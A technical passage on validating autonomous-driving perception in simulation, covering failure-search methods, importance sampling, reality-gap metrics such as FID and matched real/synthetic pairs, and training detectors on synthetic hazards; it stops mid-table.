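IRT can help decide which scenes to inspect. Ramachandran and colleagues compared the success probability predicted by IRT with each model's confidence. For strong models, almost no images were mislabeled where the two agreed, and the share of wrong labels rose sharply as the gap between them grew. A similar gap could flag synthetic scenes in which a requested object is missing. These checks can expose a flawed image, but they can't show that a failure on an image that looks correct would also happen on a real road.

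### Random sampling and Bayesian optimization

The simplest search is random sampling. The program draws a random value for every parameter, generates the scene, runs the detector, records whether it failed, and repeats. If one scene in 1,000 causes a failure, finding the first failure takes 1,000 runs on average. Random sampling doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose new scenes, but all the runs can happen at the same time. If the program draws each kind of scene as often as it occurs in reality, the share of scenes that fail is also an unbiased estimate of the failure rate within the simulation.

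Bayesian optimization uses earlier results to choose the next run. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to failure, such as 1 minus the detector's confidence in a pedestrian:

1. Run a few scenes spread across the parameter ranges.
2. Fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of every untested scene and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Use a rule to choose the next scene, balancing high predicted scores against high uncertainty.
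4. Run it, add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

One such rule, probability of improvement, chooses the scene most likely to beat the best score so far. Suppose that score is 3.0. A scene close to the best one has a predicted score of 3.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it has an 84% chance of beating 3.0. A scene in an unexplored region has a predicted score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives it a 25% chance. The rule picks the first scene, which would probably improve the score only slightly, although the second could reveal a far worse failure. Another rule, Thompson sampling, draws one random version of the score surface that fits the data and runs the scene at its highest point, which is sometimes in an unexplored region.

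In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025), Awasthi, Imran and colleagues used Bayesian optimization to search for failures in a motion planner. They varied the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the distance between them. A full grid of 1,331 runs contained 56 in which the car left the road and 52 in which the planner found no path. With Thompson sampling, Bayesian optimization found both kinds of failure in fewer than 100 runs on average.

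When the search used probability of improvement and a score based on how far the car moved sideways, it missed one kind of failure in 5 of 10 attempts. The score was part of the cause, because when the planner found no path, the car never moved and the program recorded its starting position of 1.75 m, which looked safe. A perception test could have the same problem if a crashed detector reported no errors.

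A full grid is also a weak baseline. Drawing at random from the same 1,331 runs would find both kinds of failure after about 37 runs on average, and would find both within 150 runs more than 99% of the time. In a larger experiment with six parameters and 19,800 grid runs, random draws would need about 28 runs, while one of the Bayesian searches took 472. Random sampling is enough when failures are this common. Bayesian optimization should have an advantage when failures are much rarer and the score rises gradually towards them, but these experiments don't test that.

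### Adaptive stress testing

Perception errors often build up over several frames, so a search may have to choose a whole sequence of disturbances. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied it to a lidar system that detects vehicles, tracks them and predicts where they will go. They used 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes and added simulated rain:

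1. The program chooses a disturbance for the first frame, which determines how raindrops remove, shift or add lidar points.
2. The perception system processes the frame. A failure means that it loses track of a vehicle, misplaces it by more than 2 m, or predicts its final position wrongly by more than 15 m.
3. If there is no failure, the program adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to the total reward and moves on to the next frame.
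4. If the scene ends without a failure, the program subtracts a large penalty.
5. The program repeats this up to 2,000 times per scene, and tries sequences that begin with promising choices more often.

Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the failing sequence with the highest reward is also the most probable one.

Delecki and colleagues first tried the method on a single car, giving each lidar point on it a 10% chance of disappearing. Removing 15 points from one frame turned the car's detected heading by almost 180°, so the system predicted that the car would drive the wrong way. An adversarial attack, which removes the points a detector relies on most, removed 112 points. Under this model, each removed point makes a sequence nine times less likely, so the failure with 15 removed points was far more likely.

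In simulated rain, the searches found failures in these shares of scenes:

| Search method | Rain of 5–15 mm/h | Rain of 20–40 mm/h |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 22.1% | 25.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 31.7% | 51.2% |

Adaptive stress testing took 90 minutes per scene and random sampling took 60, so random sampling could have made about 50% more attempts in the same time. The extra attempts would probably not have closed the gap in heavy rain. In one of the failures, a car in the next lane was driving straight, but the system predicted that it would turn across the test car's path. Such an error could cause needless hard braking.

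The probabilities are only as accurate as the rain model. Delecki and colleagues treat the disturbances in successive frames as independent, but real rain and spray persist from one frame to the next. A sequence that is likely under the model may therefore be unlikely on the road.

### Keeping a search close to plausible conditions

A search that maximizes only the detector's error tends to end at the most extreme values allowed. To prevent this, testers can add a likelihood term:

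search score = detector's error + λ × log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of scene x in real use, and λ sets how much plausibility counts. Suppose the probability of a rain rate falls exponentially, with an average of 5 mm/h, and a detector begins to fail at 18 mm/h. A search without the extra term may report a failure at the 50 mm/h limit. With a suitable λ, it should report a failure close to 18 mm/h, a rate about 600 times as likely as 50 mm/h. If λ is too high, the search will settle on light rain and find no failure. Adaptive stress testing avoids this by heavily penalizing searches that end without a failure.

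Nobody can write down p(x) for traffic by hand, so a network has to learn it from recordings. In *Learning from Risk*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a network to compress recorded traffic into a short list of numbers, called a code, and turn the code back into vehicle paths. During training, a KL divergence term penalizes codes that stray from a distribution the network predicts for that kind of road. The program then searches among these codes instead of moving vehicles directly, while a language model sets the weights for crashes, small distances and short times to collision.

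Guided diffusion also relies on a learned model. To steer a diffusion model towards failures, a program does the following at each denoising step:

1. The diffusion model predicts a change that makes the scene look more like its training data.
2. A second calculation finds the change that would most increase the probability that the detector fails.
3. The program adds the two changes, multiplying the second by a guidance weight, and takes a small step in that direction.

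The diffusion model's prediction acts as the likelihood term. Suppose the model places cars on average at the lane centre, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the log of the failure probability rises by 2 for each metre to the right. A weight of 1 moves the average position 0.5 m to the right, which is still ordinary driving. A weight of 5 moves it 2.5 m, or five standard deviations, to a position where the model alone would almost never place a car.

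The second calculation requires access to the detector's internal gradients or another network that imitates them. Wang and colleagues also note that diffusion models need many denoising steps per scene, so large searches require a lot of computation. Every learned likelihood is higher for scenes that resemble the recordings, so if the recordings contain no floods, the search may reject a realistic flood as implausible.

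### What a found failure proves

A failure found by a search proves that one version of the system failed on one set of sensor data. This refutes any claim that the system never fails in the simulated conditions, and it gives engineers a case they can reproduce and fix. It doesn't show why the system failed or how often it would fail. A search that finds no failures proves little, because it may not have covered the scenarios in which the system fails.

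The number of failures found depends on how the program searched, so it is not a failure rate. A search that stays near the first failure it finds can produce 500 failures that are all slight variations of one scene. If the search finds only 100 in a new software version, that version may be safer, or the search may have stayed near a different scene.

Delecki and colleagues use "failure rate" to mean the share of scenes in which a search found at least one failure. Random sampling made up to 2,000 attempts per scene, so it would find a failure 86% of the time even if only one attempt in 1,000 failed. A failure rate of 22.1% is therefore compatible with a failure probability far below 1% per attempt. They also ignored failures that occurred without rain, which makes sense for studying rain but leaves out some of the system's failures.

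### Estimating a failure rate with importance sampling

Importance sampling makes it possible to look mainly at dangerous scenes and still estimate how often the system fails overall. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in real use, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails in that scene and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is

P = Σ p(x) F(x)

where the sum runs over all possible scenes. Plain sampling draws *n* scenes from p and calculates the share that fail. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of P, is

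√((1 − P) / (nP))

If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 10 million runs, of which about 100 will fail.

Now suppose the program draws scenes from another distribution, q(x), called the proposal, which contains more dangerous scenes. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × F(x)

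This is the average of [p(x) / q(x)] × F(x) over scenes drawn from q. The ratio w(x) = p(x) / q(x) is the scene's weight, and the estimate is

P ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ)

where the sum now runs over the *n* scenes tested. If a dangerous scene appears 1,000 times as often in the tests as in reality, each failure in it counts for only a thousandth.

In an idealized case, 20% of the scenes from q cause failures, and all the failures have the same weight, w. Since 0.2 × w must equal 1 in 100,000, w is 0.00005. The relative standard error after n runs is √(0.8 / 0.2n), or 2/√n, which reaches 10% at 400 runs. About 80 of those runs will fail, giving an estimated failure rate of 80 × 0.00005 / 400, or 1 in 100,000. Plain sampling would need 25,000 times as many runs to reach the same relative error.

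Ghodsi and colleagues describe an earlier system that learned the distribution of normal traffic from recordings, then adapted a second distribution, the proposal, to produce crashes more often. The system was limited to the types of road and scenario in its data.

### How poor weights ruin the estimate

Suppose half of all real failures happen in heavy rain and half in low sun, so each has a probability of 1 in 200,000. The testers know only about the rain. Their proposal produces rain failures in 20% of runs, but low-sun failures in only 1 in 10 million. In 400 runs, they will almost certainly see about 80 rain failures and no low-sun failures. Their estimate will be about 1 in 200,000, which is half the true rate, yet its standard error will be only about 10%.

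If a low-sun failure does turn up, the estimate gets worse. The failure's weight is 0.000005 / 0.0000001, or 50, so this one run adds 50/400 to the estimate and raises it to about 12.5%, which is 12,500 times the true rate. The formula is still correct on average over an enormous number of repetitions, but no single set of 400 runs gives a useful answer.

Testers can detect some of these problems by calculating the effective number of failures:

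(Σ w)² / Σ w²

where both sums run over the failures found. Eighty failures with equal weights count as 80. If 79 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, they count as only about 3. But this check can't reveal a type of failure that never appeared, so the 80 rain failures would pass it easily.

A common precaution is to draw some scenes, say 10%, from the real-world distribution. Every scene is then at least a tenth as likely to appear in the tests as in reality, so no weight can exceed 10. This prevents the most extreme errors, but 40 ordinary scenes are still very unlikely to include a low-sun failure.

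The weights also require p(x) and q(x). Bayesian optimization picks each scene using earlier results and usually provides no simple q(x), so testers can't simply reweight the failures it finds. They can use those failures to design a proposal distribution, then draw new scenes from it. The real-world frequencies in p(x) are harder to obtain. If testers believe heavy rain is half as common as it really is, every failure in heavy rain will get half the weight it should, and more runs won't correct the error.

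## Measuring plausibility and agreement with reality

Even with perfect weights, importance sampling only estimates how often a system fails in the simulator. How well that estimate carries over to the road depends on the reality gap, which testers can examine by asking four questions:

1. Could the event happen?
2. Does the sensor data look real?
3. Does the system under test respond as it would to the real scene?
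4. Does it respond for the same reasons?

The later questions are harder to answer but matter more directly to whether a test result can be trusted. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) distinguish the difference between a simulated and a real environment from the "performance gap", the difference in how well a given system does in each. A simulator with crude trees may look quite unlike the real road and still produce almost no performance gap for a detector that ignores trees. A tiny error in how wet asphalt reflects light could produce a large one.

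### Could the event happen?

The easiest checks are physical. Suppose a simulator records a van's position ten times a second, at 0, 1.5, 3.0 and 5.0 m. The van's speed jumps from 15 to 20 m/s within a tenth of a second, an acceleration of 50 m/s². That is about five times what tyres can deliver on a dry road, so a program can reject the scenario. The limit should depend on the weather. A car that takes a bend of 30 m radius at 15 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 7.5 m/s², which is possible on dry asphalt but probably not in standing water.

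A path can obey physics even though no driver would choose it. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases its scenario generator, SCENGE, on knowledge about real driving. SCENGE gives a language model 14 crash types from a US government report, 27 traffic regulations and 100 questions from driving tests. The model then generates a road user who breaks the rules, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. A second program moves the surrounding traffic to box in the car being tested and block its view. This program keeps the paths smooth by penalizing abrupt changes in motion, but it doesn't check whether several drivers would plausibly act together against one car.

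If a generated scenario starts from a known crash type, something similar has happened before. But the generator still chooses the speeds, distances and timing, so testers should compare these with crash records. For example, if an oncoming car exceeds 80 km/h in 2% of recorded left-turn crashes but in 60% of generated ones, the generated set is badly skewed, even if each crash in it is possible. Testers can also rebuild individual crashes in a simulator and compare the result with the original accident. Most crash records describe human drivers, so the lack of a matching record is only weak evidence that a scenario is implausible.

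### What human ratings miss

Thirty drivers rated the plausibility of SCENGE's scenarios at 4.765 out of 5 on average. Some scenes could be impossible even with an average this high. If 94% of the ratings were 5 and 6% were 1, the average would be 4.76.

People also judge only what they can see. A driver can say whether a pedestrian might step out from behind a truck, but not how many points a lidar would return from the pedestrian's coat. Plausibility ratings do not measure how often an event happens, and they may be too low for real hazards. A car floating across a junction could seem far-fetched to someone who has never seen a flood.

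Testers can make the ratings easier to interpret by mixing in reconstructions of real crashes and deliberately impossible scenes, without telling the raters which are which. If real crashes also average about 4.8 and impossible scenes average 2, a score of 4.765 is much stronger evidence that the generated scenes are plausible.

### Fréchet distances

For sensor data, the most familiar measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones:

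1. A network trained to recognize objects in photographs converts each image into 2,048 features.
2. A program calculates the mean μ of the features in each set and their covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together.
3. It then calculates the distance between the two sets:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

Here *r* stands for the real images, *g* for the generated ones, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower distance is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score 0.

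The Fréchet video distance (FVD) uses the same formula, but its features come from a network trained to recognize actions in video clips. Flickering rain or a van that changes colour halfway through can therefore raise the distance, even if every frame looks fine on its own.

Both measures depend heavily on which real images testers choose for comparison. Suppose the only feature is contrast, and the real images show ordinary traffic in clear weather, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The numbers are illustrative:

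| Generated images | Mean contrast | Standard deviation | Distance from clear weather | Distance from real dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dense fog | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.163 | 0 |
| Fog that is much too thin | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.093 |

The wrong fog scores 16 times better than the correct fog when the distance is measured from clear weather. A developer who chose a generator by this distance would pick the one that produces almost no fog.

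Comparing with real dense fog solves the problem, but it requires many real dense-fog images. With 2,048 features, a set needs at least 2,049 images for its covariance matrix to have full rank, and FID tends to be too high for small sets. The kernel inception distance (KID), which Aljalbout and colleagues also list, avoids this bias but still needs recordings from many separate fog banks.

### Measuring style separately from content

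Two sets of images can also differ simply because one shows more trucks. *A Style-Based Profiling Framework* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Style Embedding Distribution Discrepancy (SEDD), which is designed to exclude such differences in content.

SEDD uses an early layer of an image network, whose channels respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures. For every pair of channels, it multiplies their responses at each position and adds up the results. For example, the sum is 2 if both channels respond with a strength of 1 at the same two positions, and 0 if they respond at no positions in common. The table of these sums, called a Gram matrix, records which patterns occur together but not where. A second network compresses the matrix into 64 numbers.

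Yao and colleagues trained the system to place images from real datasets close together and images from each synthetic dataset somewhere else. SEDD₁ is the distance between the average real image and the average image of the dataset being tested. SEDD₂ compares the full distributions, using the similarities within and between the two sets. These were the results on test images:

| Dataset | Type | Used in training? | SEDD₁ | SEDD₂ |
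|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | real | yes | 0.103 | 0.085 |
| Cityscapes | real | yes | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| nuScenes | real | no | 0.143 | 0.197 |
| SHIFT | synthetic | no | 0.210 | 0.275 |
| Virtual KITTI 2 | synthetic | yes | 0.275 | 0.406 |
| Virtual KITTI | synthetic | yes | 0.316 | 0.494 |

All the real datasets score better than the synthetic ones, and the newer version of Virtual KITTI scores better than the original. Ordinary measures of image quality can get this ranking wrong. NIMA, for example, gave both virtual datasets a higher score than KITTI, probably because rendered images are cleaner than photographs.

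However, the table doesn't show that SHIFT is more realistic than Virtual KITTI 2. Training explicitly pushed the two Virtual KITTI datasets away from the real images but didn't include SHIFT. The two versions of SEDD can also rank methods differently. When Yao and colleagues tested two methods for making CARLA images look more real, each method scored better on one of the versions.

Because a Gram matrix discards positions, SEDD may barely change when a car hovers above the road. It is also untested on many of the conditions that matter here. Yao and colleagues removed night images from nuScenes and SHIFT and list extreme lighting as a limitation. Before using such a measure on synthetic night scenes, testers can run it on real night recordings. If the real recordings score as badly as a simulator does, the measure is affected by darkness.

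### Testing with matched pairs

The system under test should respond to a synthetic image as it would to the real scene, and this matters more than whether the image looks real. To check this, testers need pairs of real and synthetic images of the same scene. Virtual KITTI 2 provides some by recreating KITTI recordings frame by frame along the same camera path. Testers can also stage a scene on a test track and simulate a copy.

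Suppose testers have 200 pairs with one object in each, and the system misses 20 of the real objects and 20 of the synthetic ones:

| | Found in the synthetic image | Missed in the synthetic image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the real image | 165 | 15 |
| Missed in the real image | 15 | 5 |

Recall is 90% in both sets, but most of the misses differ, which the two totals alone would not show. Only 5 of the 20 real misses also happened in the synthetic images, so the simulator reproduced a quarter of the failures that testers wanted to find. Three quarters of the failures it produced had no real counterpart.

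Lambertenghi and colleagues call these two errors false confidence and false alarms. The 15 misses that happened only in real images are more dangerous, since a simulated test would not have revealed them. The other 15 would lead engineers to look for faults that may not exist on the road.

The share of pairs with the same result is a poor summary. Here 170 of 200 pairs (85%) agree, but 164 would agree on average if the two sets of misses were unrelated. Five misses coincide, compared with about 2 expected by chance, which is evidence of a weak link. With only 20 real misses, the true share of reproduced misses could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

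Simulated and real results would disagree somewhat even with a perfect simulator, because a detector may miss a pedestrian in one frame and find the same pedestrian in the next. Testers can measure this disagreement by comparing the detector's misses in two real recordings of the same staged scene. If the recordings share only 12 of 20 misses, 12 is a fairer target for the simulator than 20.

Paired results can also be used to estimate how much real testing the synthetic tests can replace. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe Sim2Val, which uses paired results and many extra simulated runs to correct an estimate of real performance. Its underlying technique, control variates, can at best reduce the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between real and synthetic results. In the example, ρ is 0.17, so even unlimited synthetic tests would replace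 only about 3% of the real ones. If 15 misses had occurred in both the real and synthetic tests of a pair, instead of 5, ρ would be 0.72 and the synthetic tests could replace about half of the real ones.

### Safety-aware fidelity

Not every difference between the two results matters. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, define four ways in which a synthetic image can match a real one from the same scenario:

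- Input fidelity: the pixels are similar.
- Feature fidelity: the network's internal activity is similar.
- Output fidelity: the detections are similar.
- Safety-aware fidelity: the system makes the same mistakes about objects that matter for safety.

Similar pixels guarantee similar detections only if the network's output is stable under changes of that size, and many networks are not that stable. Safety-aware fidelity can be high even when the real and synthetic images differ greatly. At low speed, it doesn't matter if a pedestrian 200 m away appears in only one of them. If a detector misses a pedestrian right in front of the car in both images, the synthetic image counts as faithful because it reproduces the failure seen on the real one.

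Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on 90 KITTI photographs. They made one synthetic version of each by transferring the style of CARLA images, one by generating a new image from the photograph's edges, and one from its depth map. They then counted safety-relevant objects that a detector found in only one image of a pair, using size in the image as a crude stand-in for safety relevance. Adjusting the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images changed the counts, so the table gives the best and worst settings:

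| Detector | CARLA style | From edges | From depth map |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

Choosing a better generator helped far more than adjusting the images. For every detector, CARLA-style images had fewer than half as many mismatches as the depth-map images, while the best adjustment improved on the worst by at most 19%. The best settings also differed between detectors, so a simulator tuned for one perception system may need retuning for another. Cheng and colleagues chose and scored the settings on the same 90 images, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new images.

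They also had the image generator DALL-E 3 create scenes from written descriptions, but could not precisely control the number and positions of the vehicles. They therefore could not compare the sets object by object, and instead compared the share of nearby objects missed in each. The 200-pair example, in which the two shares were identical, shows how little this comparison can prove.

### Ranking systems correctly

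A developer who only wants to choose the best of several systems can accept a simulator that gets the absolute numbers wrong. The sim-to-real correlation coefficient measures whether systems that do better in simulation also do better in reality:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the score of system *i* in simulation, yᵢ is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Suppose three detectors have a recall of 95%, 90% and 85% in simulated rain, and 75%, 70% and 65% in real rain. The correlation is 1, so the simulation correctly identifies the best detector, but it overstates recall by 20 percentage points. A safety case that limits the miss rate could not use the simulated recall figures.

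A robotics study shows how much simulators can differ in this respect. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with more than 1,100 trials on real robot arms. Five control models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, performed the same nine tasks. The tests changed the visual conditions, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects:

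| | Average rank correlation with real trials | Most damaging change |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | layout (new objects not tested) |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | layout |
| REALM | 0.70 | new objects |
| Real robots | – | new objects |

A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on the wrong weakness. Its average also combines very different results. It ranked the models perfectly when the wording changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the visual conditions changed. A simulator that works for one hazard may therefore be useless for another. These figures are uncertain, because ranking five models at random would give a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

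Training the models briefly on data from REALM raised the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Perception testers can rarely do this in a safety test, because a retrained detector is no longer the system they meant to evaluate.

### Does the system use the same evidence?

A detector can give the same answer to a real and a synthetic image for different reasons. It might recognize a real pedestrian by the person's shape and a pasted-in pedestrian by the sharp outline left by editing. The results agree, but the synthetic test doesn't measure how well the detector recognizes pedestrians when fog blurs their shape.

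In November 2026, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, reported a way to look for such differences:

1. A program gradually changes an image until the system's output shifts by a set amount, such as a slightly different steering value, while keeping the changes as small and smooth as it can.
2. The places where it changed the pixels most form a map of the evidence that was decisive for the output.
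3. The program makes such a map for the real image and another for its synthetic counterpart, averages each over a 16 × 16 grid, and calculates the mean squared difference.

A second version of the measure first groups the evidence by type of object, such as road, sky or pole. This showed that poles, traffic lights and vegetation tended to have less influence in the synthetic images than in the real ones.

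To check that the method can detect a real difference, Safaei and colleagues trained one copy of a steering network to rely on a small patch in the corner of the image and another to rely on the road. They set the patch so that both copies' outputs matched the original network's equally well, which meant that comparing outputs alone could not distinguish the copies. The first copy's map gave the patch 3.5 times the weight expected by chance, and it was about twice as far from the original network's map as the second copy's map was.

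The main experiment combined 96 pairs of images, ten image generators and three systems, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines, for a total of 2,880 cases. In 426 of them (14.8%), the synthetic image had high apparent fidelity, judged by its appearance and the system's output, but the decisive evidence did not match.

Because the cut-offs are relative ranks, about 13.5% of cases, or 389, would fall into this group if apparent fidelity and matching evidence were unrelated, which makes that count less alarming. It still matters that the count isn't close to zero, as it would be if a good-looking image with the right output usually meant the right evidence. On 60 further pairs from scenes that the generators had not been trained on, the correlation between output agreement and the difference in evidence was between −0.07 and −0.02 for the three systems, whereas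 a reliable link would have made it strongly negative.

Safaei and colleagues also tried to correct the problem through training. They trained one generator normally and nine others with extra penalties, six of which included a penalty for mismatched evidence. None of the nine matched the evidence significantly better than the ordinary one, and the three aimed at the steering system produced visibly poor images. An earlier study by the same group found an improvement with a lighter adjustment method, but it also used a different test, so the reason for the failure is unclear.

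The results have several weaknesses:

- "High" fidelity was sometimes low in absolute terms. In the example chosen to illustrate the lane-line system, the outputs scored 0.20 out of 1 for agreement, compared with an average of 0.12. This is hardly the right answer for the wrong reason.
- The appearance score measures similarity to the matching Virtual KITTI image, not to the real photograph.
- A second method of mapping the evidence agreed well with the first for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87), but barely for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). For those two systems, it is uncertain which cases are true mismatches.
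- The planted-patch check worked only for the steering system.
- The 96 pairs come from three scenes recorded with one camera in ordinary driving, so they don't show what happens in fog or floods.

Computing a map takes about a second per image, so testers can use the method to pick out pairs for closer inspection. A match in the evidence rules out only one possible problem.

### What 235 studies measured

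Few researchers follow the gap all the way from sensor data to test results. In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure or reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving:

| What the studies did | Number of 235 |
|---|---|
| Proposed a way to reduce the gap | 179 |
| Compared simulation directly with matched real data or tests | 132 |
| Combined at least two kinds of measure | 61 |
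| Used Fréchet or kernel distances | 18 |
| Had no substantive evaluation | 16 |
| Reported pass/fail or disengagement rates | 8 |
| Combined all four kinds of measure | 3 |

The four kinds of measure cover sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even a study that uses all four may not show that an error in the sensor data changed a test's outcome. An improved image may leave the car's behaviour unchanged. A small timing error can turn a pass into a fail if the car was already close to braking too late. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for public sets of paired real and simulated runs that report the full pass/fail table, as in the 200-pair example, and separate routine scenarios from borderline ones.

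Outsiders can rarely check the results, because 188 of the studies released no code, data or other material. The mapping covers only English-language papers since 2018, so it leaves out any better unpublished work by developers.

### Hazards with no real counterpart

Paired tests are hardest to run for the hazards that most need simulation. Researchers cannot record 200 tornadoes crossing a road. Only three of the 235 studies used a chamber that produces artificial rain, fog or spray.

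Testers can validate milder versions of the hazard and see how the agreement changes with severity. If a simulator reproduces 80% of real misses in water 2 cm deep, 70% at 8 cm and 50% at 20 cm, they have good reason not to trust it at 50 cm, where they have no real data. Stable agreement at those three depths would be more encouraging, but a new effect, such as the car starting to float, can appear in deeper water. Even the rain measurements used to validate sprinklers stopped at 20 mm/h. Under UN guidelines, developers should justify any extrapolation beyond the tested range.

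Testers can also validate the parts of a hazard separately, by measuring how a lidar responds to still water in a tank, how a camera responds to low sun, and how the car brakes on a wet track. These measurements support each part of the model but not how the parts combine, and a detector may fail only when glare and reflections occur together.

Running the scene in several simulators helps expose the quirks of any one of them, but Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that agreement between simulators doesn't show that they match reality. For example, if they all model water as a flat mirror, they will all misrepresent a flood full of mud and leaves.

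Without real data on a hazard, a failure in simulation is more useful than a pass, because engineers may trace it to a weakness that also appears in conditions they can test. When the hazard eventually occurs on the road, they can rebuild the scene from the recording and check whether the simulator reproduces what the car did. This check is fair only if they have not already used the recording to tune the simulator.

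## Training perception systems on synthetic hazards

Engineers also train perception systems on generated fog, floods and debris, because a detector trained on few examples of a hazard will probably miss it. This can improve results on real roads, but the gains are often smaller than they first appear. Tests that use images from the same generator also become harder to trust.

### Mixing, pre-training and targeting

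The simplest method is to add synthetic images to the real ones and train on both. Training reduces the network's average error, so 1,000 synthetic images can easily outweigh 100 real ones. Developers can prevent this by giving the two sources fixed weights:

total loss = α × average loss on real images + (1 − α) × average loss on synthetic images

*Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) sets α to 0.5 with ten synthetic images per real one, so the real images keep half of the influence and each counts ten times as much as a synthetic image. The paper recommends a lower α as the synthetic images get better.

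The best mix of synthetic and real images varies. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (2026) found that one synthetic image for every two real ones worked best on rural Chinese roads, and that too many synthetic images made detectors worse. It also cites an experiment in which accuracy peaked at 80% synthetic data. The amount of real data probably matters, since synthetic images in *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) helped most when developers had only 10% of the real ones.

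Developers can also pre-train a network on synthetic data and then fine-tune it on real data. Mohamed and Huang pre-trained detectors on foggy versions of 270,000 images and fine-tuned them on about 800 real foggy ones. A detector without this pre-training had an average precision of 25.5 in real fog. Pre-training lowered the score to 24.5–24.9 at the default learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the network, but raised it to 25.7–26.1 at ten times that rate. However, they tested the detector without pre-training only at the default rate, so a higher rate might have helped it too. They also compared the learning rates on the test images. The older fog images that people had found less realistic produced the largest gain, to 26.7.

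A more selective method is to find scenes where the current detector fails, generate similar ones, retrain the detector on them and repeat. DriveDreamer-RSI, described below, works this way.

### Dream4Drive and the effect of longer training

In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the gains earlier studies reported from synthetic data came partly from longer training. Those studies usually pre-trained a model on synthetic data and then fine-tuned it on real data, for twice as many epochs (passes through the training data) in total as the comparison model, which was trained only on real data.

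On nuScenes, a detector trained only on real data had an average precision of 34.5 after the standard number of epochs. A detector also trained on data from Panacea, an earlier generator, scored 37.1, an apparent gain of 2.6 points. But when Zeng and colleagues trained the first detector for twice as long, still only on real data, it scored 38.4. The best score in their comparison for a detector trained with an earlier generator's data was 38.1.

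Their own generator, Dream4Drive, inserts new objects instead of regenerating the existing layout. It extracts depth, surface directions and edges from a real video, places a 3D model in the scene, and uses a video model to render the result with shadows and reflections. They inserted ten kinds of object into seven scenes and took six frames from each video. This gave 420 samples, or about 1.5% of the 28,130 real ones. At a higher image resolution, the detectors scored:

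| Training length | Real data only | With objects simply pasted in | With Dream4Drive | Gain from Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 | 4.6 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 | 1.4 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 | 1.4 |

With longer training, the gain from Dream4Drive shrinks by more than two thirds, and simple pasting ends up giving no gain. At the lower resolution, training twice as long cut Dream4Drive's gain from 1.6 points to 0.3. Much of the early benefit therefore seems to come from faster learning, and a developer could also get that benefit by training longer on real data.

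The remaining 1.4 points don't seem to depend on a lucky choice of scenes, since two other random sets of seven scenes gave 44.3 and 44.5 after triple-length training. But Zeng and colleagues report only one score at each training length for training on real data alone, so we don't know how much that score varies from run to run.

Using 35 scenes instead of seven lowered the score after triple training to 43.6, only half a point above the score with real data alone. Adding rainy and night-time versions of the 420 samples raised the score slightly, from 44.5 to 44.8. After triple training, Dream4Drive improved average precision by 4.1 points for buses and 3.2 for construction vehicles, but lowered it by 1.5 for bicycles.

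### DriveDreamer-RSI and its validation scenes

In November 2026, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, described a system that generates data for a detector's weakest scenes over three rounds:

1. It runs the detector on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, picks the 75 with the lowest scores, and lists up to four weak object classes in each.
2. For each of these scenes, it finds 16 training clips with a similar road layout and similar movement of the car.
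3. An AI agent edits the first frame of each clip by inserting objects or changing the weather, checking the result of each edit before choosing the next.
4. A video model turns the edited frame into labelled video from six cameras.
5. The detector trains on the real data and all the synthetic data so far, and the next round begins.

| Training data | Synthetic frames per real frame | Average precision |
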